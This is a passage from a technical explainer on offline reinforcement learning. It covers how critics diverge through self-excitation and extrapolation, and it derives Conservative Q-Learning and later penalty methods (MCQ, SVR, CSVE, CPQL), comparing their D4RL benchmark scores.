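An eigenvector of $A$ is a pattern of gaps that $A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. Each update multiplies the part of $u$ along that pattern by $1 + \eta\lambda$, so that part shrinks if $\lambda$ is negative and grows if $\lambda$ is positive. For complex eigenvalues, the sign of the real part determines which happens. When the gap grows, training on the error makes the error larger, which Yue and colleagues call *self-excitation*. They call the largest eigenvalue of $A$ the *Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure*, or SEEM.

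Suppose there is one recorded pair $x$, and its target uses the value of one unseen pair $x^*$. Then $A$ is a single number. Let $G(x,x) = 1$, $G(x^*,x) = 1.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and suppose the prediction for $x$ is 1 below its target. One step raises that prediction by 0.1 and also raises the value of $x^*$ by 0.12.

| | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A = 1.2\gamma - 1$ | 0.188 | −0.04 |
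| Rise of the prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rise of the target | 0.1188 | 0.096 |
| Gap after one step | 1.0188 | 0.996 |
| Gap after 100 steps | about 6.4 | about 0.67 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the target rises faster than the prediction. The estimate converges below $\gamma = 1/1.2 \approx 0.83$ and diverges above it. A kernel ratio of 1.2 is not unusual, since even the straight line $wa + b$ trained at $a = 0.4$ has a ratio of 1.21 at $a = 1$.

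The reward doesn't appear in $A$, so a network can diverge even on a task where every reward is zero. If the prediction starts above its target and $A$ is positive, both fall ever faster. Taking the maximum over actions makes a long fall unlikely, because once the value of $x^*$ drops below that of another action, the other action replaces it in the target. Nothing comparable interrupts a rise, because the action whose value rises fastest still has the highest value.

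Yue and colleagues tested SEEM on D4RL tasks with a three-layer critic. When they varied the discount factor $\gamma$, the runs with a clearly positive SEEM were the ones whose predictions eventually passed a million. Within single runs, SEEM rose sharply when the values began to inflate, but this timing alone is weak evidence because the kernel and the predictions come from the same growing weights. Varying $\gamma$ is a better test, although it also changes how much ordinary bias accumulates. At $\gamma = 0.99$, though, a fixed bias would have to be about 10,000 per backup to reach a million by accumulation alone. In one AntMaze run, however, the values rose while the raw eigenvalue stayed low, and the eigenvalue showed a rise only after Yue and colleagues normalised the kernel.

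### Why the highest-rated actions sit at the edge

Self-excitation requires that updating the values of recorded actions also strongly changes the values of the actions in the target. In ReLU networks, updates have this effect even on distant inputs. For a two-layer ReLU network without normalisation, Yue and colleagues prove that the kernel between an input $x$ and its multiple $\lambda x$ grows at least in proportion to $\lambda$. In a network with two inputs, they found that a small change in the prediction at $(0.1, 0.2)$ came with a change about 4.5 times as large at $(4, 4)$.

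An update that raises the values of recorded actions therefore tends to raise the values of extreme actions more. The actor chooses more and more extreme actions until it reaches the limits of the permitted range. This helps explain why the chosen actions stop changing, as the derivation requires. In the diverging runs, Yue and colleagues found that the policy's actions had almost the largest norm (length) the task allows, while the recorded actions had much smaller norms.

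*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) gives results for four datasets: one from Hopper, one from a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, and two from AntMaze, one with an extra-large maze. The norms are divided by the largest possible norm, and each result is an average over five training runs.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Actions that maximise the critic |
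|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| pen-cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 |

These critics had no layer normalisation. If each component of the action has the same limits, a value of 1 means every component is at its limit, so 0.95 leaves little room in any direction.

These critics were trained with offline SARSA, which uses the next action recorded in the dataset, so no unseen action entered a Bellman target. After that training, a policy searched for the actions that the critics rated highest, and the search still ended at the edge. Extrapolation can therefore send an actor there without any feedback loop. With ordinary Bellman targets, the values found at the edge would also have gone back into training.

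The gap between the columns shows that the actions the critics rated highest were quite unlike most of the recorded ones. A large norm doesn't prove that an action is bad, because full torque is sometimes the right choice.

### From growth to a crash

In the one-sample example the gap grows by 1.88% per step, because the kernel stays constant. In a real network the kernel grows with the weights. Multiply every weight of an $L$-layer ReLU network by $p$, and ignore the biases, which matter less and less as the weights grow. The output is then multiplied by $p^L$, each gradient by $p^{L-1}$ and the kernel by $p^{2(L-1)}$. For $L = 2$, the output and the kernel both grow as $p^2$, so the relative growth rate of the gap is proportional to the gap itself:

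$$\frac{du}{dt} = C\lambda u^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u(t) = \frac{u_0}{1 - C\lambda u_0 t}$$

This function reaches infinity at a finite time, when its denominator becomes zero, whereas exponential growth never does. Until then, $1/u$ falls linearly, so a short stretch of training is enough to predict when the network will crash.

Yue and colleagues tested this on a toy problem because the explosion on D4RL happened too quickly to capture. A point moves around a plane in one of eight directions, and all rewards are zero, so the correct value is 0 everywhere. The dataset was 100 random state-action pairs, and the critic was a two-layer network with 200 hidden units, trained by plain gradient descent with $\gamma = 0.99$. A straight line through the values of $1/\|u\|$ from step 450 to step 500 crossed zero at step 605. When training continued, the predictions and weights stopped being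 valid numbers at that same step.

Most practitioners use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update, so that very large gradients no longer produce very large steps. Once the gradients settle in one direction, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. For a diverging network with $P$ weights, Yue and colleagues derive

$$\|\theta_t\| \approx \eta\sqrt{P}\,t, \qquad \|u_t\| \text{ grows as } t^L$$

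Training no longer crashes at a fixed time, but the values still have no upper limit. On D4RL tasks, the predictions of a three-layer critic grew roughly with the cube of the number of steps, which matches the formula.

The theory describes training in a steady state, where the chosen actions stay fixed and the kernel changes only in overall size. Yue and colleagues observed this state in all their locomotion and AntMaze tasks but say they don't know why it arises. Their analysis also takes the target from the current critic instead of the slowly averaged target network that most methods use. Averaging delays the rise of the target, so we can't tell from their equation whether a standard algorithm would diverge under the same conditions. In a separate experiment on reduced datasets, adding an averaged target network to a basic actor-critic method improved its scores, and adding a second critic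 improved them further.

### Three datasets for Hopper

Evidence also comes from DDPG, a standard actor-critic method with an averaged target network. In three Hopper experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, a DDPG agent learned without controlling the robot, and each time it performed much worse than the agent that had gathered the data.

In the *final buffer* experiment, one agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions to provide good coverage. A second agent then learned from everything the first had stored. The second agent's value estimates were still highly unstable, and its performance suffered.

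At the other extreme, the *imitation* experiment trained DDPG on a million transitions from a fully trained expert. Copying the expert would have given a good policy, but DDPG soon moved to actions that the expert never took and that the critic overrated. The value estimates diverged rapidly, and the agent failed to learn.

In the *concurrent* experiment, the one with two copies learning side by side, poor data can't explain the failure, because the acting copy learned well from the same transitions. What differs is how close the data are to each copy's own choices. The acting copy keeps adding transitions that start with the actions it currently prefers, apart from a little noise. Its twin may prefer other actions, and nobody tries those. In terms of the kernel equation, $X^*$ stays near $X$ for the acting copy but can move away from it for the twin. (This is only an analogy, because Yue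 and colleagues exclude online learning from their theory: new transitions disturb the steady state.)

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three causes. The most obvious is *absent data*, and the imitation experiment is the clearest case.

*Model bias* arises when an action can have several outcomes. If an action leads to a good state half the time and a bad one otherwise, but the dataset contains only one attempt, which happened to go well, the critic learns as if the action always succeeds. This probably mattered little in Hopper, where the simulated physics has no randomness.

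*Training mismatch* can occur even when the data cover every action. The loss weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the dataset, so an action that makes up 0.1% of the data contributes about 0.1% of the loss. The network can fit that action badly with little effect on the total loss, even if the learned policy takes it all the time. Giving such pairs more weight helps only if the dataset contains them, so it may have helped little in the imitation experiment.

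### Older divergence results and what networks add

Researchers knew long before deep networks became common that learned values could diverge. Leemon Baird published the standard counterexample, which uses a linear value function, in 1995. Yao (2023) recounts in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that it was first used to show that TD(0), the simplest bootstrapping method, can diverge. Later gradient TD algorithms removed the divergence, but they converge slowly on this example.

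A case with a single weight $w$ shows how such examples work. Let the prediction be $w$ for one state-action pair and $2w$ for the pair that follows it, with no reward. A step on the first pair changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(2\gamma w - w) = \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

so $w$ moves away from the correct value of 0 whenever $\gamma > 0.5$. This is the one-sample case again, with a kernel ratio of 2. Now suppose that the data also contain the second pair, after which the episode ends without reward. Training on that pair adds $-4\eta w$, and the total of $\eta(2\gamma - 5)w$ always moves the weight towards zero.

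Data from the policy under evaluation would contain the second pair, since that policy takes the action. This is one reason it matters which policy collected the data. According to Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar's summary of earlier results, TD methods with linear value functions converge when the samples come from the policy under evaluation, and may diverge when they come from another. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proved a related result for SARSA(0), which uses the action actually taken next in its target. Its weights may oscillate forever but can't leave a bounded region. However, Fairbank and Alonso's *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* constructed examples that diverge even with a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest predicted value.

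The *deadly triad* is the usual name for the combination behind these failures: bootstrapping, function approximation (a formula or network instead of a table) and off-policy learning (training on another policy's data). Yue and colleagues use the matrix $A$ to show what each one contributes:

- Without bootstrapping, the target contains no prediction. The term $\gamma G(X^*,X)$ disappears, and what remains is ordinary supervised learning.
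- Without function approximation, training on recorded pairs leaves the unseen pairs in $X^*$ alone, so the same term is zero.
- With data from nearly the same policy, $X^*$ is close to $X$, and $A$ is close to $-(1-\gamma)\,G(X,X)$. A kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so this matrix has no positive ones.

With all three present, $A$ can have a positive eigenvalue, but it need not.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for an altered problem. In that problem, taking an action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the action's initial value in the table. If that value were carelessly set to 1,000, the learner would overestimate the action, and the error would spread to earlier steps. The entry itself would stay at 1,000, though, because no update changes it.

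In a network, by contrast, training on the recorded pairs raises the wrong value itself. Linear value functions can do this too, but their kernel is fixed and their errors grow exponentially. A network's kernel grows with its weights, which can make training crash in finite time. The old counterexamples needed carefully chosen features to link one state's value to another's, but ReLU critics form such links on ordinary robot data by extrapolating. All the neural networks that Yue and colleagues trained on Baird's counterexample converged.

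The amount of data also matters. Yue and colleagues note that complete recordings help suppress divergence, because the state that supplies one target also appears, with its recorded action, as the start of the next transition. When they kept only a random 1% of the transitions in the D4RL locomotion datasets, most of the remaining transitions no longer had their successor in the data. The values then diverged in every algorithm they tried, including methods designed to penalise unseen actions or to keep the policy close to the data.

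## The case for penalising the values of unseen actions

The most direct way to stop this feedback loop is to train the critic to predict low values for unseen actions, as Kumar and colleagues do in *Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL).

The argument for penalising the values of unseen actions is that overrating an action can ruin the policy, while underrating one only makes the policy miss an opportunity. In the single-state example, where the recorded actions stop at 0.4, a critic that underrates everything beyond them leads the policy to pick 0.4, which is worth 0.01 less than the best action. The straight-line critic leads it to pick 1, which is worth 0.25 less. Bootstrapping widens the difference, because the maximum skips underrated actions and so keeps their errors out of the Bellman targets. Caution has less of an advantage when the data are poor. If the recorded actions ran only from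 0 to 0.1, the cautious choice would be worth 0.16 less than the best action.

A critic that reliably underestimates a policy's value also provides a lower bound on how well the policy will perform on average. A hospital would want such a bound before using the policy to treat patients.

### The loss of Conservative Q-Learning

CQL adds one term to the usual critic loss. Let $y(s,a)$ be the Bellman target, $\mu(a|s)$ a distribution over the actions to penalise, and $\alpha \geq 0$ the strength of the penalty. The critic minimises

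$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big]$$

The first half of the penalty lowers the average predicted value of actions drawn from $\mu$, and the second half raises the average for recorded actions. Where $\mu$ matches the data, the two cancel, so the penalty falls on actions that $\mu$ favours more than the behaviour policy did.

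The term that lowers values would be enough for a lower bound, and the term that raises them makes the bound less pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the raising term has to use the dataset's own action distribution. With any other distribution, the penalty would increase the estimated value of some policy.

That leaves the choice of $\mu$. The dangerous actions are those with the highest predictions, so $\mu$ should concentrate on them. CQL picks the $\mu$ that maximises the expected prediction plus the entropy $-\sum_a \mu(a)\log\mu(a)$, a measure of spread that stops $\mu$ from collapsing onto one action:

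$$\max_\mu \; \sum_a \mu(a)\,Q(s,a) - \sum_a \mu(a)\log\mu(a)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, gives $\mu(a) = \exp(Q(s,a))/Z$, where $Z = \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a))$. Then $\log\mu(a) = Q(s,a) - \log Z$. When this goes back into the objective, the terms in $Q$ cancel and only $\log Z$ remains. The penalty becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]$$

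Most people mean this version when they refer to CQL. The log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation to the maximum, and with $n$ actions it exceeds the largest prediction by at most $\log n$. Its derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is $\mu(a)$, so the penalty pushes down each action's prediction in proportion to $\exp(Q(s,a))$. If three actions have predictions of 10, 5 and 5, the first receives 98.7% of the downward pressure. Dividing all the rewards by ten leaves the task unchanged, but the predictions become 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the first action's share drops to 45%, which makes the penalty much less selective.

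With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral that the program has to estimate from sampled actions, and the estimate is noisy when there are many joints. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested a second variant, which draws the penalised actions from the previous policy and weights each by the exponential of its predicted value. On human demonstrations of a simulated hand handling a pen, this variant scored 55.8, compared with 37.5 for the first. But in a medium-sized AntMaze it scored 4.6, compared with 61.2 for the first.

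### What the penalty does to each value

Suppose the critic is a table with a separate entry for every pair. For one state, the loss is

$$\alpha\sum_a \big(\mu(a)-\beta(a)\big)Q(a) + \tfrac12\sum_a \beta(a)\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big)^2$$

The derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ is $\alpha(\mu(a)-\beta(a)) + \beta(a)(Q(a)-y(a))$. Setting it to zero and dividing by $\beta(a)$ gives the minimiser:

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

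Take two actions, one common and one rare, with $\alpha = 1$ and a $\mu$ that gives them equal weight.

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data, $\beta$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of the penalty, $\mu$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\mu/\beta - 1$ | −0.44 | 4 |
| Change in the value | +0.44 | −4 |

The average value under $\mu$ changes by $0.5 \times 0.44 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1.78$. Under $\beta$ the changes average to zero, so a policy that copies the data keeps its value. In general, the average under $\mu$ falls by $\alpha\sum_a(\mu(a)-\beta(a))^2/\beta(a)$, which is zero if $\mu = \beta$ and positive otherwise. Without the second half of the penalty, the two actions' values would fall by 0.56 and 5, and their average under $\mu$ would fall by 2.78.

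The rare action in this example does appear in the data. A dataset with a million records of this state would contain 100,000 examples of the action, and the critic could estimate its value precisely. CQL would still lower that value by 4, because the formula includes the action's share of the data but no measure of how uncertain its value is.

The example also shows why $\alpha$ is hard to choose. The penalty applies at every step and accumulates through bootstrapping, as overestimates do. If every state had the same shortfall of 1.78, the total with $\gamma = 0.99$ would be 178. With rewards between 0 and 1, true values lie between 0 and 100, so the resulting "lower bound" would be negative, below any return the policy could get. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the total would be a more reasonable 1.8. For continuous control, Kumar and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ automatically during training, which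 instead requires choosing a target for the gap between the two halves of the penalty.

### The two lower bounds

Two theorems make the guarantee of underestimation precise. Both apply to a fixed policy $\pi$ and values stored in a table. The matrix $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair (or one state) to the next under $\pi$, and multiplying by $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ gives the discounted sum of a quantity over the current and all later steps.

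Theorem 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues covers the first half of the penalty on its own. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leq Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha\left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{\mu}{\hat\beta}\right](s,a) + \left[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{|\mathcal D|}}\right](s,a)$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the share of each action in the data, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of records of each state-action pair, and $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on how random the environment is. The last term allows for the chance that a few recorded attempts went better than usual. If $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh this term, every prediction is a lower bound on the true value.

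Theorem 3.2 covers the full penalty with $\mu = \pi$. It bounds only the average prediction over the policy's actions, $\hat V(s)$:

$$\hat V(s) \leq V^\pi(s) - \alpha\big[(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1} D\big](s) + \text{sampling error}, \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Individual actions may now be overrated, as the common action was in the worked example, but only those that the data cover relatively well. Any $\alpha > 0$ gives a lower bound if the data are exact, and the $\alpha$ needed with finite data shrinks as the dataset grows. However, $D(s)$ is zero in any state where the policy copies the data, and if it stays zero along the whole path that follows, no $\alpha$ can offset the sampling error.

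The log-sum-exp version also requires the actor to change slowly enough to stay close to $\mu$, because this $\mu$ comes from the critic and not from the actor. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the actor with a learning rate of 0.00003, compared with 0.0001 or 0.0003 for the critic.

They also prove that, in a table, the policy with the highest penalised value is the one that maximises

$$J(\pi,\hat M) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}[D(s)]$$

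where $J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the policy's return in the problem that the dataset describes, and the average runs over the states $\pi$ would visit there. $D$ grows as $\pi$ departs from the data, so a penalty on values acts as a constraint on the policy too. From this they derive a guarantee that the learned policy does at worst slightly less well than the behaviour policy, with a margin that shrinks as the data grow.

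### Actions with no data at all

Both theorems assume that every penalised action has some probability in the data, which excludes the actions the penalty is meant for. If $\beta(a) = 0$, the squared error does not involve $Q(a)$, leaving only the term $\alpha\,\mu(a)\,Q(a)$. This term is linear in $Q(a)$, so the loss keeps falling as the prediction goes to minus infinity.

The assumption may hold for discrete actions, but it almost never holds for robot torques. In Hopper, recorded states almost never repeat, so $\hat\beta$ gives probability 1 to the one action recorded in each state and 0 to all others. Kumar and colleagues make the assumption for simplicity. They extend the lower bound to neural networks with a tangent-kernel argument that covers single gradient steps, and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

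Unlike a penalty with fixed $\mu$, the log-sum-exp penalty weakens as the predicted value falls, because its gradient with respect to an action's value is proportional to $\exp(Q)$. If each action's value were a separate table entry, an unseen action's value would still fall without limit, but only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

In a network, shared weights provide the resistance. Let the critic be the line $Q(a) = wa$, with one recorded action at 0.4 and the whole penalty on the unseen action at 1. The loss is

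$$\alpha(w - 0.4w) + \tfrac12(0.4w - y)^2$$

and it has a minimum at $0.4w = y - 1.5\alpha$. The prediction for the unseen action can't fall without dragging the recorded one down, and the squared error resists that. But the recorded action now has a value $1.5\alpha$ below its target. In a table, the same penalty would have raised it by $\alpha$.

How far the penalty lowers an unseen action's value, and how much it distorts the values of recorded actions nearby, depends on how the network generalises. A flexible network can sharply lower the value of an unseen action right beside a recorded one, while a less flexible network distorts the recorded action's value too. The theorems don't bound either effect, and a penalty may not prevent divergence, as the runs by Yue and colleagues on 1% of the data showed.

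### Predicted and true values in the 2020 experiments

The bound held well on ordinary datasets. Kumar and colleagues compared each critic's average predicted value for its policy with the discounted return the policy earned. The table gives the prediction minus the return on three Hopper datasets. The two ensemble columns use the lowest prediction among several critics, a common way to reduce overestimation. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data but does not penalise the critic.

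| Dataset | CQL | CQL, first half only | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.9 |
| hopper-mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| hopper-medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.3 |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated values, and the second half of the penalty made the bound much tighter, as the theory predicts. The evidence covers only one robot, and it averages over states, so it can't confirm a bound that should hold in every state.

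A second measurement supports penalising the critic over constraining the policy alone. Kumar and colleagues sampled random actions in each state and subtracted the critic's value for the recorded action from its highest value among the samples. On expert data for Hopper, this difference was positive throughout BEAR's training and kept growing. The constraint kept bad actions out of the Bellman targets, but generalisation still led the critic to value them above the recorded actions, and BEAR's performance eventually deteriorated. With CQL, the difference was generally negative and performance did not show the same decline.

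CQL's benchmark gains in 2020 were largest on data from several policies. On mixtures of random and expert behaviour, it scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2d and 110.5 on Hopper, compared with earlier bests of 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. It scored 61.2 and 53.7 in the medium AntMazes, where no other method exceeded 8, and about 15 in the large ones, where all the others scored 0. It also did well on Atari games with very little data. With 1% of the recorded play of Q*bert, it scored 14,012 points, and the next best method scored 384.

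On data from a single policy, CQL's margins were small, and on random data for Hopper it was slightly behind (10.8 against 12.0). With 10% of the Atari data, it scored below older methods on two of five games. Kumar and colleagues describe CQL's variants as the only methods that improve on behavioural cloning in the Adroit tasks, which use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. On one of the pen datasets, however, cloning scored 56.9 and the better CQL variant 40.3.

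### CQL as a baseline in 2026

CQL has since become a baseline that newer methods are expected to beat. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with seven other methods and their own. Averaged over 15 locomotion datasets, CQL scores 67.3. TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to the actor's objective, scores 67.5, and IQL, which trains its critic only on recorded actions, scores 68.9. On eight Adroit datasets, CQL and behavioural cloning both average 11.7. In AntMaze, CQL scores 50.6, far above TD3+BC's 27.3 but below IQL's 63.0.

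These figures come from older training runs. CQL's AntMaze and Adroit scores are those Kumar and colleagues published in 2020. Of CQL's 15 locomotion scores, 14 match those listed by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who took them from an earlier reproduction. The comparison therefore shows how CQL performs against other methods with old settings, and is little evidence of what careful tuning could now achieve.

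Kim and Oh found that CQL's scores on the Walker2d datasets changed sharply with $\alpha$, and they cite three earlier papers that report the same sensitivity. As the arithmetic above suggests, a small $\alpha$ may not offset the overestimates, while a large one produces values so low that they no longer help to rank the actions.

Later methods also use a penalty, but change where it applies or how far it lowers the values. Some calibrate it against the value of a reference policy or apply it only where the data cover few actions. Another penalises only physically impossible actions and uses a critic with layer normalisation. Each of the four methods below corrects a specific flaw in CQL.

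### A target instead of a push

CQL pushes unseen actions down with no level at which to stop. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes the value function drop steeply at the edge of the data and hinders policy learning. An unseen action does no harm as long as its prediction is below that of the best recorded action, even if the prediction is too high. Their method, MCQ, therefore gives unseen actions a target of their own:

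$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\big], \qquad y' = \max_{i \leq N} Q(s,a_i'), \quad a_i' \sim \hat\beta$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. A generative network $\hat\beta$, trained to imitate the data, generates $N$ actions for the state, and the target $y'$ is the highest prediction among them. The second term is a squared error, so it has a minimum even for actions with no data.

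In the single-state example, the target for the unseen action at 1 would be about 0.99, the value of the best recorded action, whereas the straight-line prediction was 1.11. The true value is 0.75, so the action remains overrated by 0.24, but the policy no longer gains by choosing it. In theory, MCQ subtracts a small amount from the target to break the tie. The practical algorithm omits this step because the best of $N$ sampled actions is usually a little worse than the best recorded one. This margin is thin, so the unseen action can still come out ahead if the network misses its target slightly.

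For a table, Lyu and colleagues prove that the values of recorded actions end up between those of the behaviour policy and those of the best policy that uses only recorded actions. Another of their propositions states that "no erroneous overestimation will occur", but the bound behind it is weaker than that. The target can exceed the best value in the data by

$$\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\big)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

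where $\epsilon$ bounds the distance between the imitating network's action distribution and the true one. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $N = 10$, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the allowance is about 18. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ it is about 2. The guarantee thus depends on an accurate model of the behaviour policy, which CQL does without.

In Kim and Oh's comparison, MCQ scores much higher than CQL where the recorded behaviour is weak. It scores 31.8 against 7.9 on random data for Hopper, and 64.3 against 47.0 on medium data for HalfCheetah. CQL does better on the two large AntMazes, scoring about 15 on each against MCQ's 2.5 and 7.5.

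### Sparing the actions that the data contain

In the worked example, CQL lowered the value of a rare action by 4 even though the dataset contained that action. *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this flaw with a method called SVR, which penalises the values of all unseen actions and keeps the ordinary Bellman updates for actions in the data.

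The difficulty is to tell the two groups apart without checking each action. SVR does it through a known defect of *importance sampling*, a way of estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. To estimate an average under $u$ from actions drawn from $\beta$, one multiplies each sample by $u/\beta$. Actions with $\beta = 0$ never appear among the samples, so the estimate misses them. For any quantity $h$, the shortfall is

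$$\sum_a u(a|s)\,h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[\frac{u(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}\,h(s,a)\right] = \sum_{a:\;\beta(a|s)=0} u(a|s)\,h(s,a)$$

The terms for recorded actions cancel exactly, whether the actions are common or rare, and only the terms for unseen actions remain. A penalty built on this difference would penalise neither action in the worked example.

The exact cancellation requires the true probabilities $\beta(a|s)$, which have to be estimated. When an action is rare, a small error in this estimate changes the penalty a great deal. For example, if $u$ is 0.33 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the weight is 330. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier penalties for failing to guarantee convergence to an optimal policy. They checked SVR's theoretical properties in a small maze with a tabular critic, and in 2023 they reported state-of-the-art performance on a range of D4RL control tasks. Kim and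 Oh's comparison does not include SVR.

### Penalising states

CQL bounds the policy's value in every recorded state, which may be more caution than a good policy needs. Chen and colleagues settle for a bound on the average over states. Their method, CSVE, trains a second network $V(s)$ to predict the value of a state under the current policy, and penalises that network:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - V(s)\big)^2\Big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}[V(s)]\Big)$$

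The penalised states $s'$ come from a learned model of the environment, which predicts the state that follows when the current policy acts in a recorded state. Because the model predicts only one step ahead, its errors can't build up over many steps. The critic then learns from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ on recorded transitions.

In the tabular case, the minimiser has the same form as CQL's, with state frequencies in place of action frequencies. The theorems also share the weakness of CQL's, because they assume that the penalised states occur in the data. When states are continuous, a predicted next state almost never occurs in the data.

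CSVE gives no guarantee for unseen actions, and Chen and colleagues warn that an ordinary actor could fail with it. They train the actor mainly to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that are better than average by the critic's estimates. Another term rewards actions whose predicted next state has a high value. The penalty matters most for this term, where it discourages the actor from choosing actions that lead away from the data. Performance improved as the term's weight increased, but degraded or collapsed when the weight was too high.

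CSVE averages 74.8 on the 15 locomotion datasets, against 67.4 for CQL, and scores higher on 11 of them. CSVE also uses a different actor, so the gain might not come from the penalty. Chen and colleagues therefore gave CQL a similar actor, and its average dropped to 60.6. AWAC, which uses the same kind of imitation without penalising any values, averaged 65.8. The actor alone therefore doesn't explain the result, although these controls can't separate the effect of the state penalty from that of the extra term that goes with it. A computationally heavy ensemble method averaged 76.7, higher than all of these.

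### Using more of each recorded path

All the penalties so far leave the Bellman target dependent on the learned policy's next action. Kim and Oh keep CQL's penalty and change the target. Their method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, takes it from an online algorithm of 1994 that blends the critic's prediction with what happened next on the recorded path:

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,Q_{\theta'}\big(s_{i+1},\pi(s_{i+1})\big) + \lambda\,G_{i+1}\Big]$$

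With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary target. In the earlier example, the target was 60.4 but should have been 40.6. If the recorded path gives $G_{i+1} = 40$, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the target to 50.5.

Repeated updates with whole trajectories converge to the value of a mixture policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. Only a share $1-\lambda$ of each backup then uses the predicted value of an action the actor selected. If each of these predictions is too high by $b$, the accumulated bias levels off at $\gamma(1-\lambda)b/(1-\gamma)$. In the earlier calculation with ten worthless actions, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ halves this bias from 152 to 76. A smaller $\alpha$ is then enough to offset the overestimation, and CPQL's scores on Walker2d varied less with $\alpha$ than CQL's did.

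Using the recorded path in the targets biases them towards the recorded behaviour. If the data come from a poor policy, the targets fall below what a better policy could earn. Kim and Oh acknowledge that one-step targets, which correspond to setting $\lambda$ to 0, may be preferable on low-quality data. In practice they also cut the paths to five steps.

Their theory guarantees that the mixture performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. Lyu and colleagues had already proved a comparable result for MCQ in the tabular case without sampling error, although the CPQL paper describes the guarantee as new for conservative methods. The guarantee applies to the mixture, but the actor that CPQL trains is the learned policy alone. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the mixture becomes the behaviour policy and the guarantee becomes almost trivial.

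CPQL's scores are within 2% of the best on 22 of 29 datasets. The table gives average scores for the penalty methods in Kim and Oh's comparison.

| Method | Locomotion (15 datasets) | Adroit (8) | AntMaze (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| MCQ | 79.2 | 15.5 | 46.4 |
| CSVE | 74.8 | 21.1 | – |
| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

CPQL's lead over CQL in AntMaze comes from the medium and large mazes and from one of the two small ones. In the other small maze, CQL scores 84.0 and CPQL 68.6. The Adroit averages depend almost entirely on two pen datasets, because no method reaches 15 on any of the other six. As with CQL, many of the rival scores come from older papers, so part of each gap may be due to differences in tuning and implementation rather than the change to the penalty or target.

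## The case for staying with actions the data contain

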